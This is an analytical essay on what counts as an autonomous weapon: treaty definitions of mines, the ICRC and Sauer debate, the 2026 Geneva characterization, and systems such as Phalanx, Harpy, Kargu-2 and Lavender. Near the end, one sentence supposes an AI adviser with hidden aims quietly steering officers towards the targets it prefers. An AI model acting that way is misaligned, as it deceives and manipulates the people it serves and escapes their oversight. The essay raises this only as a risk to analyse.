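People who write about the risks of AI disagree about how much attention autonomous weapons deserve. Some critics of *Slaughterbots* complained that it drew attention away from what they considered the real danger, AI that improves itself without limit. In *Nothing Wrong With AI Weapons*, Bogosian argued that the effective altruism movement, which tries to work out how to do the most good, should not spend effort opposing autonomous weapons, and criticised the Future of Life Institute for doing so.

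Simmons-Edler and colleagues, by contrast, think that autonomous weapons have received too little attention compared with superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability, although their danger is nearer and requires fewer assumptions about future technology. A humanitarian lawyer could likewise complain that the billion-drone army distracts from simpler weapons. A munition that attacks the wrong lorry can kill people this year, and a reader who pictures autonomous weapons as a worldwide swarm may not realise that this munition is also an autonomous weapon.

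Some reports on AI safety leave the subject out. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025), which governments commissioned from a large group of experts, excludes lethal autonomous weapons because it covers general-purpose AI and classes these weapons as a use of "narrow AI" built for a specific task. Its other reason is that other forums already discuss them. The series still focuses on general-purpose AI. According to the Quebec AI institute Mila, the first report of the UN's scientific panel on AI also leaves out military uses and lethal autonomous weapons. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026) calls military uses an important part of AI safety but does not examine them.

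Other forums do deal with autonomous weapons. Bruun, Palayer and Boulanin report in *Artificial intelligence and international peace and security* that the discussions expanded from Geneva to New York in 2025. "Narrow AI" accurately describes a munition that has learned to recognise tanks, but not the drones that Amodei describes, which a general-purpose AI would coordinate. Safety researchers and diplomats could easily both overlook such an AI. The researchers may leave it to the diplomats because it commands weapons, while the diplomats in Geneva concentrate on how a weapon selects its targets and say much less about who commands a million of them.

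Rules written for today's weapons would help with some of the larger dangers. The ICRC wants to ban autonomous weapons that target people and limit how many strikes other autonomous weapons can make. A state that followed both rules could not build the swarm in *Slaughterbots*. But it could still connect its early-warning system to missiles aimed at fixed targets, or give one person command of a large fleet of drones that attack only vehicles.

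## Whether landmines are autonomous weapons

A landmine is about the simplest thing that anyone calls an autonomous weapon. It may contain no computer, only a pressure plate, a spring and an explosive charge. A soldier buries it and leaves, and it may explode weeks later under whoever steps on it. Some lawyers and governments count it as an autonomous weapon because nobody chooses its victim. Others think this stretches the term too far, because a pressure plate does not select anything.

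### The treaty definitions

Amended Protocol II, the CCW's protocol on mines, defines a mine as a munition that lies on, beneath or close to the ground or another surface and that its makers designed to explode through the "presence, proximity or contact" of a person or vehicle. The Ottawa Convention, the 1997 treaty that bans anti-personnel mines, uses almost the same words. It defines an anti-personnel mine as one designed to be set off in one of these ways by a person, and able to incapacitate, injure or kill.

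Neither treaty mentions autonomy or depends on the technology in the trigger. A tripwire, a magnetic sensor and a camera with image-recognition software can all make a munition explode when somebody comes near. The Ottawa Convention would ban a mine that used AI to recognise soldiers, just as it bans any other anti-personnel mine.

Amended Protocol II defines an anti-personnel mine as one "primarily designed" for a person to set off. The Ottawa Convention uses the same definition without the word "primarily", which its drafters left out so that a manufacturer could not escape the ban by claiming that a mine had some other main purpose. Delegations in Geneva had a similar argument in 2026 and rejected a primary-purpose test for autonomous weapons.

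Both treaties also distinguish between mines that the victim sets off and explosives that a soldier sets off. The Claymore, an American device that sprays steel balls in one direction, can work either way. If a soldier watches a path and presses a switch when an enemy patrol appears, the soldier chooses the target, and the Ottawa Convention does not forbid the Claymore. If the soldier connects it to a tripwire and leaves, no person chooses the target, and the Claymore is an anti-personnel mine.

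### Why the Red Cross counts mines

The ICRC also distinguishes mines that victims set off from those that soldiers set off, and it calls the first kind "rudimentary" or "unsophisticated" autonomous weapons. These mines meet each part of its functional definition. A person activates the mine by arming it. The mine's sensor is a plate or a wire, and its target profile is a certain amount of weight or pull. When something applies that weight or pull, the mine explodes without further human action. The person who laid it does not know who or what will set it off, or when.

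The ICRC also cites mine law to support its view that an attack with an autonomous weapon begins at activation. Amended Protocol II applies several of the usual rules on attacks at the time someone lays a mine, so an engineer who lays mines on the path to a village well cannot argue that the attack happened only later, when a villager stepped on one.

The US Department of Defense takes a similar position in its Law of War Manual, a guide for military lawyers. The manual says mines may count as rudimentary autonomous weapons because a person or vehicle, rather than the operator's decision, sets them off. But it then contrasts mines with weapons that have more sophisticated functions and can select or engage targets automatically. This leaves some doubt about whether the manual counts a mine as selecting its target.

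Directive 3000.09 excludes mines, but this does not show whether the Pentagon considers them autonomous, because the directive also excludes unguided munitions, which hardly anyone would call autonomous. The exclusion could become important as mines improve. On a plain reading, a mine with a camera and trained recognition software is still a mine, so it would not need the senior approval that the directive requires for a loitering munition running the same software.

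### The objection that a mine selects nothing

Frank Sauer, head of research at the Metis Institute of the Bundeswehr University Munich, disagrees with the Red Cross about whether the simplest mines are autonomous weapons. Sauer (2024), in *An Ethical Mine Field?*, argues that a tripwire mine has only two states, off and on. It does not select targets, so it cannot tell a soldier from a civilian, which he says is why 164 countries had prohibited such mines when he wrote. He distinguishes these from anti-tank mines with sensors, and accepts that a mine has autonomy, "albeit crude", if it has a sensor and a feedback mechanism that performs target selection.

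Sauer and the ICRC agree that anti-personnel mines are indiscriminate but explain why differently. The ICRC says people have handed the choice of target to a device, while Sauer says no choice is made. The ICRC therefore treats tripwire mines as an early warning about autonomy, but Sauer's reasoning implies that they are unsafe because they have too little of it.

The "off or on" point is not enough by itself to support the argument, because every weapon either fires or does not. Even a loitering munition with a neural network either dives or does not. It makes more sense to ask whether a weapon can avoid attacking something within its reach. A tripwire mine rarely can, because a soldier, a child or a deer can each pull the wire hard enough to set it off.

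Some very simple mines do select on this test, however. A buried anti-tank mine usually needs well over 100 kilograms of pressure, so a person can normally walk across it, while a tank or a loaded farm trailer will set it off. A stiff spring is enough to separate people from heavy vehicles. Sauer might not accept this as selection, since he requires sensors and feedback, but he would need to explain why a spring that responds to weight is not a sensor.

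A supporter of the broad view can also reply that a tripwire mine does have a target profile, but a very wide one that covers anything that moves the wire. A wide profile makes the mine more dangerous, so it is a poor reason to exclude the mine from a definition. Norway made much the same argument in Geneva when it objected to South Africa's use of the word "positively".

Sauer's usage is closer to the ordinary meaning of "select", since people do not usually say that a rake on the lawn selects the person who steps on it. The ICRC's usage is more helpful for deciding who is responsible, because a soldier who lays a tripwire mine gives up the choice of victim as completely as one who releases a drone to find targets by itself.

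### A mine that separates tanks from cars

Sauer's main example is the Panzerabwehrrichtmine (PARM), a German anti-tank mine from the Cold War. Soldiers hide it on a tripod beside a road and run a thin fibre-optic cable across the road. The mine measures the light passing through the cable and fires when it drops below a set level, which happens when a tank squeezes the cable enough or its tracks break it. A car presses too lightly to set off the mine. When the mine fires, a warhead like that of an anti-tank rocket flies horizontally into the side of the tank.

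PARM has no AI and uses 1980s technology, but it goes through the whole sequence of an autonomous weapon. Soldiers choose the road and how long the mine stays active before it deactivates itself, but they do not choose which tank it attacks. Its target profile is a loss of light, which indicates pressure and, in turn, a tank.

Each of these substitutions can fail. Sauer describes a heavy civilian lorry with a pebble stuck in its tyre. The pebble concentrates the lorry's weight on one small spot, the cable bends as it would under a tank, and the mine fires. PARM cannot be switched off remotely to prevent this.

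He then imagines a successor that would keep the cable and add a heat-sensitive camera, a microphone and software trained to recognise the Russian T-72 tank. It would fire only if the object was as heavy as a battle tank, had the shape of a T-72, and gave off the right heat, exhaust and noise. Soldiers could switch the mine on and off over an encrypted network.

Sauer argues that this mine would be under more human control than the old one, even though its machinery does more. His standard is that the user can foresee what the weapon will do and take back control while it operates, and that somebody can therefore answer for the outcome. Both mines select their own targets, so people lose no control over selection by switching to the new one, which also has a narrower target profile and an off switch.

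This is convincing for the lorry with the pebble, because the lorry would fail at least the tests of shape and sound. The new mine would be less able to avoid errors about who is in the tank. Ukraine and Poland have also used T-72s, and a friendly T-72 has the right weight, shape, heat and sound, as does an enemy T-72 whose crew is driving out to surrender. Soldiers could switch off the mine in either case if they noticed in time and the link worked.

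Sauer asks what should happen if the link fails, but leaves the question open. If the mine shuts down, an enemy could use a radio jammer to open a path through the minefield. If it stays active, it is as hard to stop as the old PARM.

He also asks how rare a false alarm would have to be, one in a million or one in ten million. Suppose an army places 500 of these mines along roads that civilians still use, 200 civilian vehicles pass each mine every day, and the mines stay active for 60 days. That makes 500 × 200 × 60 = 6 million passes. At one error in a million passes, the army should expect six attacks on civilian vehicles. At one in ten million, the chance of at least one attack is about 45 percent. The calculation treats errors as independent, which is optimistic because all 500 mines would run the same software, and a combine harvester misidentified by one mine could be misidentified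 by others.

A stricter profile also misses more tanks. Russian crews have covered some of their tanks with improvised steel cages to protect them from drones, and a caged tank may not look much like a T-72. An army under attack would be tempted to loosen the profile.

These problems do not refute Sauer's comparison, because the old mine is lawful and probably worse at avoiding civilians, although he gives no error rate for it. He calls anti-tank mines a niche case. They stay in one place and attack objects that are military by nature, so the argument would not apply to a mine that recognises people.

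Under Article 2 of the Ottawa Convention, a mine designed for vehicles does not become an anti-personnel mine just because it has an anti-handling device, which explodes when someone tries to move the mine. He is therefore mistaken when he suggests that the convention permits anti-tank mines only if they lack such devices.

### Three mines under paragraph 25

Under the September 2026 characterization, a LAWS is capable of identifying, selecting and engaging a target without intervention by a human operator. Engagement is easy to establish, since any working mine applies force by itself. The results for the other functions depend on the mine:

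| | Anti-personnel pressure mine | PARM | Naval mine that launches a torpedo |
|---|---|---|---|
| What it senses | Weight | Pressure on a cable | Underwater sound |
| What it can pass over | Very light objects | People and most cars | Surface ships |
| Does it identify and select? | Disputed | Probably | Yes |
| Do people usually choose the specific target? | No | No | No |
| Is it a LAWS? | Unclear | Probably | Yes, unless states exclude it |

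The naval mine is the clearest case. The US Navy's CAPTOR, a Cold War weapon, was a capsule moored in deep water with a torpedo inside. It worked without an operator and attacked only submarines, which it distinguished from surface ships by sound. When it detected a submarine within range, it released the torpedo, which then searched for the submarine and homed in on it.

Whether a pressure mine is an autonomous weapon depends almost entirely on the meaning of "identify". At the March 2026 session, according to a United Nations transcript, Pakistan recalled its warning that the word could refer to three things. It could mean engineers building a target profile into a weapon. People do this for a mine when they choose the strength of its spring, but that does not show that the mine identifies anything. It could mean positive identification as international humanitarian law requires it, but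 a pressure plate cannot establish that somebody is a combatant. Or it could mean that sensors sort objects at the moment of use. A pressure plate does this in a minimal sense, by separating objects heavy enough to trigger it from lighter ones.

A pressure mine can be a LAWS only on the last of these meanings, and even then some governments would object. Algeria described identification as the phase in which a system detects, recognises and classifies potential targets. A pressure plate detects weight, but it is hard to argue that it recognises a person. Brazil wanted a clear definition of the term, while Russia thought that trying to write one would be futile. Governments can therefore make a reasonable case for either including pressure mines in the characterization or excluding them.

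PARM is a stronger candidate because its designers set the threshold to separate tanks from cars, but it still only compares a measurement with a limit, as the pressure plate does. If a carefully chosen threshold is enough for identification, a buried anti-tank mine that pedestrians do not set off should probably count as well. Paragraph 25 could then cover many anti-tank mines but not anti-personnel mines, which are worse at distinguishing soldiers from civilians.

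The first sentence of subparagraph (a) helps to keep mines within the definition, because someone who chooses the weight that triggers a mine has only set a characteristic of its targets. The exception for targets that people have determined will rarely apply to mines, but on the chair's reading in the United Nations transcript of 4 September, it could cover an ambush in which engineers watch a particular column of tanks approach and place mines in its path. It would not cover a tractor that arrived the next day while the mines were still active, because nobody had chosen the tractor.

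### Silence in Geneva

More than 30 delegations discussed the characterization on the morning of 2 March 2026, and none named mines as an example, according to the United Nations transcript. The United States listed existing weapons that it regards as LAWS: active protection systems (which shoot down projectiles aimed at a vehicle), close-in weapon systems, loitering munitions and air defences. It said that states had used such weapons "for decades and without legal controversy". States have also used mines for decades, but their use has been legally controversial.

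Singapore asked other delegations to name weapons that should count as LAWS but that the draft left out. The few speakers who followed before lunch did not suggest mines. On 31 August, the first delegations to comment on paragraph 25 did not mention mines either, according to the United Nations transcript of that session.

In March, the United States cited the mine protocol, Amended Protocol II, as a drafting model because it defines weapons by their design. The United States wanted the characterization of LAWS to refer to design or intended use. Russia proposed replacing "target" with "manpower", so that a LAWS would be a weapon that identifies, selects and engages people. Russia did not discuss mines, but an anti-personnel mine would have fitted that wording better than PARM or a torpedo mine.

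China has argued, including in March, for leaving out long-established weapons. This would exclude most mines because of their age, though not necessarily the one Sauer imagines. States could reach the same result with subparagraph (c).

### What each side gains

Counting mines as autonomous weapons appeals to supporters of a new treaty mainly because it gives them a precedent for regulation dating back to 1907. The Hague rules of that year required drifting contact mines at sea to become harmless within an hour after the people who laid them lost control of them. Moored mines had to become harmless as soon as they broke loose. States now discuss similar requirements for drones that lose contact with their operators.

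Amended Protocol II went further and set numerical standards. For anti-personnel mines that must destroy themselves, at most 10 per cent may fail to do so within 30 days. A backup must ensure that no more than one in 1,000 still works as a mine after 120 days. These standards limit how long the danger lasts but do not improve how a mine chooses its targets. They do show that states can agree on figures, and Sauer thinks armed forces will have to set figures for the accuracy of AI mines.

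Most states first restricted landmines, then banned only anti-personnel mines, the kind that people set off by stepping on them or coming near. Drawing on this history, the ICRC wants rules on autonomous weapons to make the same distinction between people and objects.

The ICRC's *Working Paper Submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) suggests a ban on lethal autonomous weapon systems that are designed or used so as to be "triggered by the presence, proximity or contact of one or more persons", wording that comes almost directly from the mine treaties. The ban would also apply if the target profile "otherwise represents" people, which would cover a drone that recognises a human shape from far away. The 'or used' wording would extend the ban to a weapon designed to target vehicles if soldiers set it up so that people trigger it.

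The borrowed words could create a problem for the proposal, because if paragraph 25 includes anti-personnel mines, the ban would outlaw them under the CCW. The United States, Russia, China, India and Pakistan belong to Amended Protocol II, which allows them to use these mines under certain conditions, and none of them has joined the Ottawa Convention. They could easily see the proposal as a second attempt to make them accept a mine ban. Negotiators could avoid this by adding a sentence that leaves mines to the existing treaties, but that would mean admitting that the new treaty does not cover all autonomous weapons.

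The Convention on Cluster Munitions bans weapons that scatter many small bombs, but it exempts a munition with fewer than ten submunitions if, among other conditions, each can detect and engage a single target object and can destroy and deactivate itself. The ICRC cites this exemption as an example of limits on the number of strikes. But the exemption also favours weapons with sensors over weapons without them, in line with Sauer's argument about anti-tank mines.

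Governments that would rather exclude mines can point out that mines already have their own body of law. Having two sets of rules for one weapon can cause confusion, and a delegation could exploit any difference between them. This is a good argument for excluding landmines but a weak one for excluding the torpedo mine, which fits paragraph 25 more clearly than other mines do but is covered least by mine law. Amended Protocol II does not apply to anti-ship mines at sea. The 1907 rules deal mainly with mines that explode on contact, although they also require a torpedo to become harmless if it misses.

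Counting landmines as autonomous weapons creates a problem for campaigners too. If mines qualify, armies have used autonomous weapons for well over a century, and states can no longer ban the whole category in advance, as they did with blinding lasers. Campaigners can still ask for an early ban on particular types.

### States leaving the mine ban

The precedent has weakened since 2025. Estonia, Finland, Latvia, Lithuania and Poland have withdrawn from the Ottawa Convention, according to UN News' *UN urges adherence to mine ban treaty* (2026). The withdrawals took effect between December 2025 and February 2026. All five countries border Russia, which never joined.

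Ukraine could not leave in the same way, because a withdrawal does not take effect while the withdrawing country is at war. In July 2025 it tried to suspend its obligations instead. The convention has no provision for suspension, and the attempt was unlawful according to a monitoring report summarised by the Counter-IED Report. Lebanon, by contrast, decided to join, and the UN human rights chief, Volker Türk, praised the decision.

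In October 2024, Sauer described how the Baltic states, Finland and Poland were planning defensive lines in which networked anti-vehicle mines that soldiers could switch off remotely were central. Within six months, all five governments had announced that they wanted to leave the treaty banning anti-personnel mines, so they evidently did not think better anti-vehicle mines were enough.

More than 150 countries remain in the mine-ban convention, and the ICRC reports a vast decrease in mine victims since the ban. However, five countries have left, and a sceptic could conclude that a ban on autonomous weapons would last only until its members felt threatened. The ICRC acknowledges that military powers are reluctant to give up mines before their potential adversaries do. The five countries that left are still parties to Amended Protocol II, so its restrictions will apply if they lay anti-personnel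 mines again.

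## How the definitions sort weapons already in use

Mines are the simplest weapons that anyone counts as autonomous, but armies also own guns, missiles and drones that do far more between activation and impact. These are better evidence of whether autonomous weapons already exist. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2023) described LAWS as not yet in widespread development. The ICRC, which counts close-in guns, active protection systems and some loitering munitions as autonomous weapons, calls the use of autonomous weapons in armed conflict "already a reality". By 2015, at least 30 countries had defensive weapons that could attack on their own under human supervision.

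The definitions differ on how much a person must do for a weapon not to count as autonomous. The person may pick the target, approve a target that software has found, or only watch and be ready to stop the attack.

### Guns that defend ships, bases and tanks

The Phalanx, a radar-guided gun that protects ships from missiles, entered service with the US Navy in 1980, and more than twenty other countries have adopted it. According to Sari's *Target Selection by Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026), the gun searches for objects, evaluates the threat, tracks it, fires and checks the result without operator input during the engagement. Navies accept this autonomy because a fast missile leaves the crew only seconds to react.

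A related American system, C-RAM, defends bases against rockets, artillery shells and mortar bombs. According to a speaker at an expert meeting covered in the ICRC's *Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2016), the commander decides when to switch it on and can switch it off at any time. Its computer receives constant updates on the flight paths of civilian and friendly aircraft and works out the zones in which it will fire. Rounds that miss destroy themselves in the air, which reduces the danger to people below.

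The speaker said that nobody had reported any harm to civilians in 11 years. When participants asked whether a person could really intervene at that speed, the speaker replied that C-RAM operated only for limited periods. Operating for short periods leaves fewer chances for a mistake, but it does not help anyone stop a particular burst.

Trophy protects tanks and other armoured vehicles from rocket-propelled grenades. Its radar detects an incoming projectile, and its computer calculates whether it will hit the vehicle. If so, Trophy fires small metal balls at the projectile.

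In 2018 the United Kingdom told the Geneva talks that weapons such as the Phalanx, a close-in gun, do not select targets. As Sari recounts, Britain argued that the gun detects what fits the parameters its controller has set, but cannot both detect and select a target through its own reasoning. This standard is nearly as demanding as the old British doctrine on understanding a commander's intent, and hardly any weapon in service would meet it. The United States took the opposite view in March 2026, when it listed close-in guns among existing LAWS.

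### Harpy and the choice of a radar

Harpy is an Israeli loitering munition that searches an area for air-defence radars and dives on any whose signal matches its library of hostile radars. The last human decision is to launch it. Christof Heyns, the UN rapporteur, listed Harpy in 2013 as a robotic weapon in use.

The American HARM missile homes in on radar signals much as Harpy does, but the crew normally fires it at a radar they have already identified, while Harpy selects the radar itself. Most definitions therefore count Harpy as autonomous and leave HARM out.

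Sari points out that one kind of weapon can function as the other. Some missiles lock on to their target only after launch, and the operator fires them expecting them to find the intended one. If the operator widens the search area until the missile could lock on to any radar of the right type, the missile works like Harpy. An army could make this change without altering the missile.

Harpy's maker, Israel Aerospace Industries, has said that a person is always in the loop when its weapons acquire targets, but its promotional material describes Harpy as detecting, engaging and destroying radars autonomously. Both statements could be true if "in the loop" includes the person who launches the weapon, but then the phrase would apply to almost any weapon.

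### What the UN panel reported from Libya

The Kargu-2, a small Turkish quadcopter with an explosive charge, became the most cited example of an autonomous weapon because of one passage in a UN report. In March 2021 a panel of experts on Libya described how forces loyal to the commander Khalifa Haftar had retreated during fighting there a year earlier. According to the passage, which Article 36 quotes, unmanned combat aircraft or "lethal autonomous weapons systems such as the STM Kargu-2" hunted down the soldiers and their supply convoys and "remotely engaged" them. The panel added that the autonomous weapons "were programmed to attack targets without requiring data connectivity" with an operator.

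The passage does not report that a Kargu-2 killed anyone while working by itself, although many people took it as the first report of a machine killing someone on its own initiative. It joins two kinds of weapon with "or", so it does not establish which kind carried out any particular attack. "Programmed to attack" describes what the Kargu-2 could do, and "remotely engaged" could equally describe an attack by a drone with an operator. STM, the manufacturer, has said the drone cannot attack unless an operator presses a button.

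Sari adds that even if the panel was right, its account does not show that the drone developed and formally validated its targets on board, as a military headquarters would. He thinks no deployed weapon can realistically do all of this yet. But a weapon does not have to replace a headquarters to be a LAWS. Harpy, for example, clearly selects its own targets without replacing a headquarters.

The passage is reasonable evidence that a weapon with an autonomous mode was on the battlefield, but poor evidence that anyone used that mode. It therefore only weakly supports the statement by Hendrycks and his co-authors that armed forces probably first used fully autonomous drones in Libya. Whether the Kargu-2 meets the Geneva characterization is a separate question, because that characterization depends on what a weapon is capable of doing.

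### Ukrainian drones that lose their link

Pilots steer most small attack drones in Ukraine by watching the picture from an onboard camera. Jammers can cut the radio link, and hills and buildings can block it as the drone descends towards its target. Developers have therefore added software that finishes the attack:

1. The pilot finds a vehicle on the screen and marks it.
2. The software follows the vehicle from one camera image to the next.
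3. If the link breaks, the drone keeps steering towards the marked vehicle until it hits.

In March 2025 Kateryna Bondar, a researcher at CSIS, estimated that autonomous navigation raised the share of drones that hit their targets from 10–20 per cent to 70–80 per cent. At those rates, an army needs five to ten drones per hit without the software and fewer than two with it. Conditions at the front vary too much for these figures to be exact, but even a much smaller improvement would explain the demand for the software. In July 2025 the company Auterion announced that it would supply Ukraine with 33,000 guidance kits under a Pentagon contract.

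A drone attack is not autonomous under the ICRC's definition if the pilot chose the target vehicle before the link broke. Circumstances also have little time to change after that choice, because a drone flying at 100 kilometres an hour covers the last 500 metres in 18 seconds.

The answer can change if the software loses sight of its target. Suppose the marked lorry drives behind a barn and two similar lorries come out. Software that follows the one most like the original is still meant to attack the target the pilot chose, though it may follow the wrong lorry. But if the software attacks any lorry once the marked one has disappeared, it selects its own target. Two drones with the same camera and explosive could differ in this way because of a single setting.

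### How much control a supervisor has

In *Meaning-less Human Control* (2021), Ingvild Bode of the University of Southern Denmark and Tom Watts examined how meaningful human supervision of air defences is. They catalogued 28 air-defence systems from public sources and studied several accidents in detail. They concluded that operators often have a minimal role. Many do not understand how the system reaches its results or know enough about the surrounding situation, and they have too little time to think.

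During the invasion of Iraq in 2003, an American Patriot air-defence battery classified a British Tornado jet returning from a mission as an incoming missile. The crew had the authority to hold fire, but they acted on the classification and fired, killing both airmen. A speaker at the ICRC's 2016 meeting said that Israel's Iron Dome, which intercepts rockets, had also misidentified friendly aircraft as threats.

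The study gives good reason to doubt that a person with a stop button will know when to press it. It cannot establish how often supervision fails, because it examines accidents, and a supervisor who correctly stops a gun rarely becomes the subject of an inquiry.

*Loitering Munitions and Unpredictability* (Bode and Watts, 2023) catalogues 24 loitering munitions and examines their use in Libya, Nagorno-Karabakh and Ukraine. Manufacturers often said that an operator had to approve each attack, but some of the munitions appeared to have a latent ability to attack without approval. Outsiders can seldom check whether an operator approved a given attack, because the wreckage looks the same either way. The catalogue relies heavily on what manufacturers publish, and they have reasons to exaggerate autonomy to buyers and to play it down to critics.

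### Software that proposes targets

A decision-support system may influence far more attacks than any loitering munition, but it does not apply force itself. In April 2024 the Israeli-Palestinian magazine *+972*, citing six anonymous Israeli intelligence officers, reported that the Israeli military had used a program called Lavender to mark as many as 37,000 Palestinians in Gaza as suspected militants. The sources said officers sometimes spent about 20 seconds on a target before approving a strike, although they knew the program was wrong in about one case in ten. The Israeli military denied using AI to identify militants and described the program as a database for cross-checking intelligence.

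If the officers' figures are right, one person could approve the whole list in about 26 eight-hour days, and about 3,700 of the names would be wrong. None of this would involve an autonomous weapon under the ICRC's definition, because a person would have approved every target and the bombs could be ordinary guided bombs.

American forces used similar software, Palantir's Maven Smart System, against Iran in 2026. *The Washington Post* reported in March of that year that the system had proposed hundreds of targets, supplied their coordinates and ranked them by importance. The software did not launch the weapons.

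SIPRI, the Stockholm peace research institute, notes that some people consider the focus of the Geneva talks too narrow. They argue that decision-support systems raise similar legal and humanitarian concerns, and that the mandate's reference to "emerging technologies in the area of" LAWS is broad enough to include these systems.

It makes sense to treat the software separately, because a limit on how long a munition may search, or over how large an area, can't be applied to a program that ranks names. Rules for such a program would have to cover the quality of its data, the time an officer spends on each name and what the officer can find out about that name. But a government that regulated only autonomous weapons could restrict a ship's gun and still let officers approve a name in 20 seconds.

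This software also matters to people who worry about catastrophe. According to the Global Challenges Foundation's *Global Catastrophic Risks 2026* (2025), commanders may rely on AI recommendations instead of waiting for a detailed analysis. The foundation considers the use of AI in nuclear command and communications the most serious long-term risk. A system used there could be dangerous just by giving bad advice.

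### The definitions compared

Under the adopted text of paragraph 25, as quoted in EJIL: Talk!'s *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026), a LAWS must be capable of engaging a target "in a way that results in loss of life". That phrase matters for defensive weapons. The table applies this text, the ICRC's definition, the five characteristics China proposed in 2022 as the test for a ban, and the various ways writers on catastrophic risk use the term.

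| Weapon | September 2026 characterization | Red Cross definition | China's five characteristics | Catastrophic-risk usage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phalanx in automatic mode | Yes, though Britain's 2018 view points the other way | Yes | No: the crew can stop it | No |
| Trophy on a tank | Disputed | Yes | No: the crew can switch it off | No |
| Harpy | Yes | Yes | No: it does not learn | Disputed |
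| Kargu-2, if it works as the UN panel described | Yes | Yes | Probably not: no sign that it learns in use | Disputed |
| Ukrainian drone that follows a marked vehicle | No, unless it can also search for targets | No | No: a pilot picks the target | No |
| Decision-support software | Not by itself, but possibly as part of a LAWS | No | No: it applies no force | Not by name, though it can add to the danger |

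Trophy is a hard case because its target is a grenade, but its metal balls might kill a soldier standing nearby. On a broad reading of "results in loss of life", that death would count and Trophy would be a LAWS. On a narrower reading, the target itself has to be a person or something with people in it, which would exclude Trophy. A participant at the ICRC's 2016 meeting took a similar view, arguing that weapons against objects are not "lethal". In March 2026, the United States included active protection systems in its list of existing LAWS, but the opening sentence of the draft at that time did not mention loss of life.

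The Phalanx raises less doubt on this point because, even if a navy uses it only against missiles, close-in weapons can also fire at aircraft and fast boats, which usually have people aboard.

The Ukrainian drone's classification depends on whether its software can do more than follow a marked vehicle. If it can't, the drone cannot select a target. If the software also has a search mode, the drone has the capability of a LAWS, even though attacks on marked vehicles fall under the exception.

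No weapon in the table has all five characteristics in China's definition, so China's column contains no "yes". Harpy comes closer than the Phalanx if its crew cannot recall it, but its signal library does not grow in flight. It also attacks only radars, so it is hard to describe its killing as indiscriminate.

Writers on catastrophic risk would disagree about Harpy and the Kargu-2. Both seem to fit the definition in the 2015 open letter, and neither is purely defensive, but both fall far short of the swarms that Amodei calls "fully autonomous weapons".

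Decision-support software could count as part of a LAWS under the phrase "operating together". Suppose a program finds vehicles in satellite images and sends their positions to an analyst, who decides which to attack. If an engineer then connects the program directly to a group of armed drones, it identifies targets for weapons that nobody directs.

Sari argues on EJIL: Talk! that the adopted wording may reach still further. The earlier phrase, "functionally integrated", would exclude a weather station whose data help a missile battery that can fire without them. In a modern network, different sensors may find the target at different times. If a component only has to be capable of contributing, many sensors and programs might count as parts of a LAWS before anyone has used them that way. Some states might then have to include them in the legal reviews that Additional Protocol I requires for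 new weapons. Sari does not think this breadth is necessarily a flaw but finds it unclear whether delegates intended it. In den Bosch told them that the new phrase meant the same as the old one.

### A function or a class of weapon

The Phalanx is autonomous in only one of its modes. For this reason, some engineers and military analysts object to treating autonomous weapons as a class. They see autonomy as something many weapons do to different degrees. One speaker at the ICRC's 2016 meeting said there was no technical difference between an "automated" and an "autonomous" system, since both can operate without human intervention once activated.

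This view has some historical support. According to CNAS, American weapons have had autonomous functions for eight decades, including a heat-seeking missile first used in combat in 1958. Weapons also use automation to navigate, manage their sensors, communicate and detect their own faults. Sari argues that even target selection is never wholly automatic, because people narrow down the possible targets before the machine selects one. For example, Harpy's crew chooses the area it searches, and people decide beforehand which radar signals to include in its library.

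If this is right, a ban on autonomous weapons would be harder to verify by inspection than the ban on blinding lasers. An inspector can examine a laser and establish whether its makers designed it to blind people, but would learn little about how a drone's owner will use it by taking the drone apart, because a software update might later add or remove a search mode.

Supporters of regulation can reply that the law already regulates functions. The Ottawa Convention permits a Claymore that a soldier sets off by hand and forbids the same device with a tripwire. Article 36's *Targeting people* (2019) takes this approach to autonomous weapons. It addresses any arrangement of people and machines that applies force before a person has evaluated the sensor data. A rule written in these terms would apply to the Phalanx in its automatic mode, a Harpy in flight, and a network that spreads the same tasks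 over several machines, but not to the Phalanx when an officer chooses each target.

This reply is convincing for rules on use, because a commander knows which mode a weapon is in and can obey a limit on the area it searches or the hours it stays active. It is less convincing for a ban on possession, since a state could keep drones with the search mode disabled and enable it when a war begins. Even a rule on use would be hard to enforce if investigators could not find out which mode a drone was in when it struck. The owner's records might show this, but an army that had broken the rule would be reluctant to hand them over.

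Focusing on target selection also leaves out some dangers. A speaker at the 2016 meeting imagined a ground robot that could attack only one kind of object, under strict limits, but could choose its own route. It might drive through a village and injure people before it had selected any target. Limits on its target profile would not protect those people, so its programmers would also have to restrict where it could drive.

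## What AI companies and the public take the term to mean

In 2026 the meaning of "autonomous weapon" began to affect AI companies' business. Anthropic lost its business with the US military after refusing to let the military use its models for "lethal autonomous warfare". Its rival OpenAI signed a contract that restricts autonomous weapons in different words. Both companies sell general-purpose AI, so they worry about weapons that would run on it. The Pentagon's definition also includes guns that have run on much simpler programs for decades.

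### Two separate scales

Autonomy in targeting is how much of the choice of target a weapon makes after somebody activates it. Intelligence is how wide a range of problems a system can solve, including ones its designers did not foresee. A system can have a lot of one and almost none of the other:

| | Little or no intelligence | A lot of intelligence |
|---|---|---|
| A person chooses each target | A rifle | An AI that only advises officers on targets |
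| No person chooses the particular target | A landmine | A drone swarm directed by an AI |

A rifle has neither intelligence nor autonomy, since the bullet goes where the soldier aims it. A landmine has no intelligence, but it is autonomous in the sense that no person chooses its victim. (Sauer would agree with that but object that the mine does not choose one either.) An AI adviser might analyze thousands of intercepted messages and explain why a certain building is probably a headquarters, but leave the decision to attack to an officer. A swarm of autonomous weapons could do the same analysis and attack the building without an officer's approval.

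International lawyers who hold the broad view call everything in the bottom row an "autonomous weapon". Writers on AI risk often use the term only for the swarm.

The two scales matter for different dangers. A commander would still not know in advance who would set off a cleverer mine. The fear that an AI will pursue its own goals applies to the adviser but not to a mine. An adviser with hidden aims could steer officers towards the targets it preferred, and a law about autonomous weapons would not cover it because a person would approve every strike.

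### An argument that changes its subject

Confusing the two meanings can make a bad argument look valid:

1. Autonomous weapons could let a handful of people rule a country without anyone else's cooperation, so states should ban them.
2. A munition that searches for enemy radars by itself is an autonomous weapon.
3. Therefore states should ban that munition.

The first premise is plausible for a very large force of drones under central command, but not for munitions that attack radars, because nobody could police a city with them. The second premise is true if "autonomous weapon" is used in the broad sense, but false if it means an AI-directed army. Neither meaning makes both premises true, so the conclusion does not follow. There may still be good reasons unrelated to dictators to restrict the munition, for instance that it might strike a radar next to a hospital.

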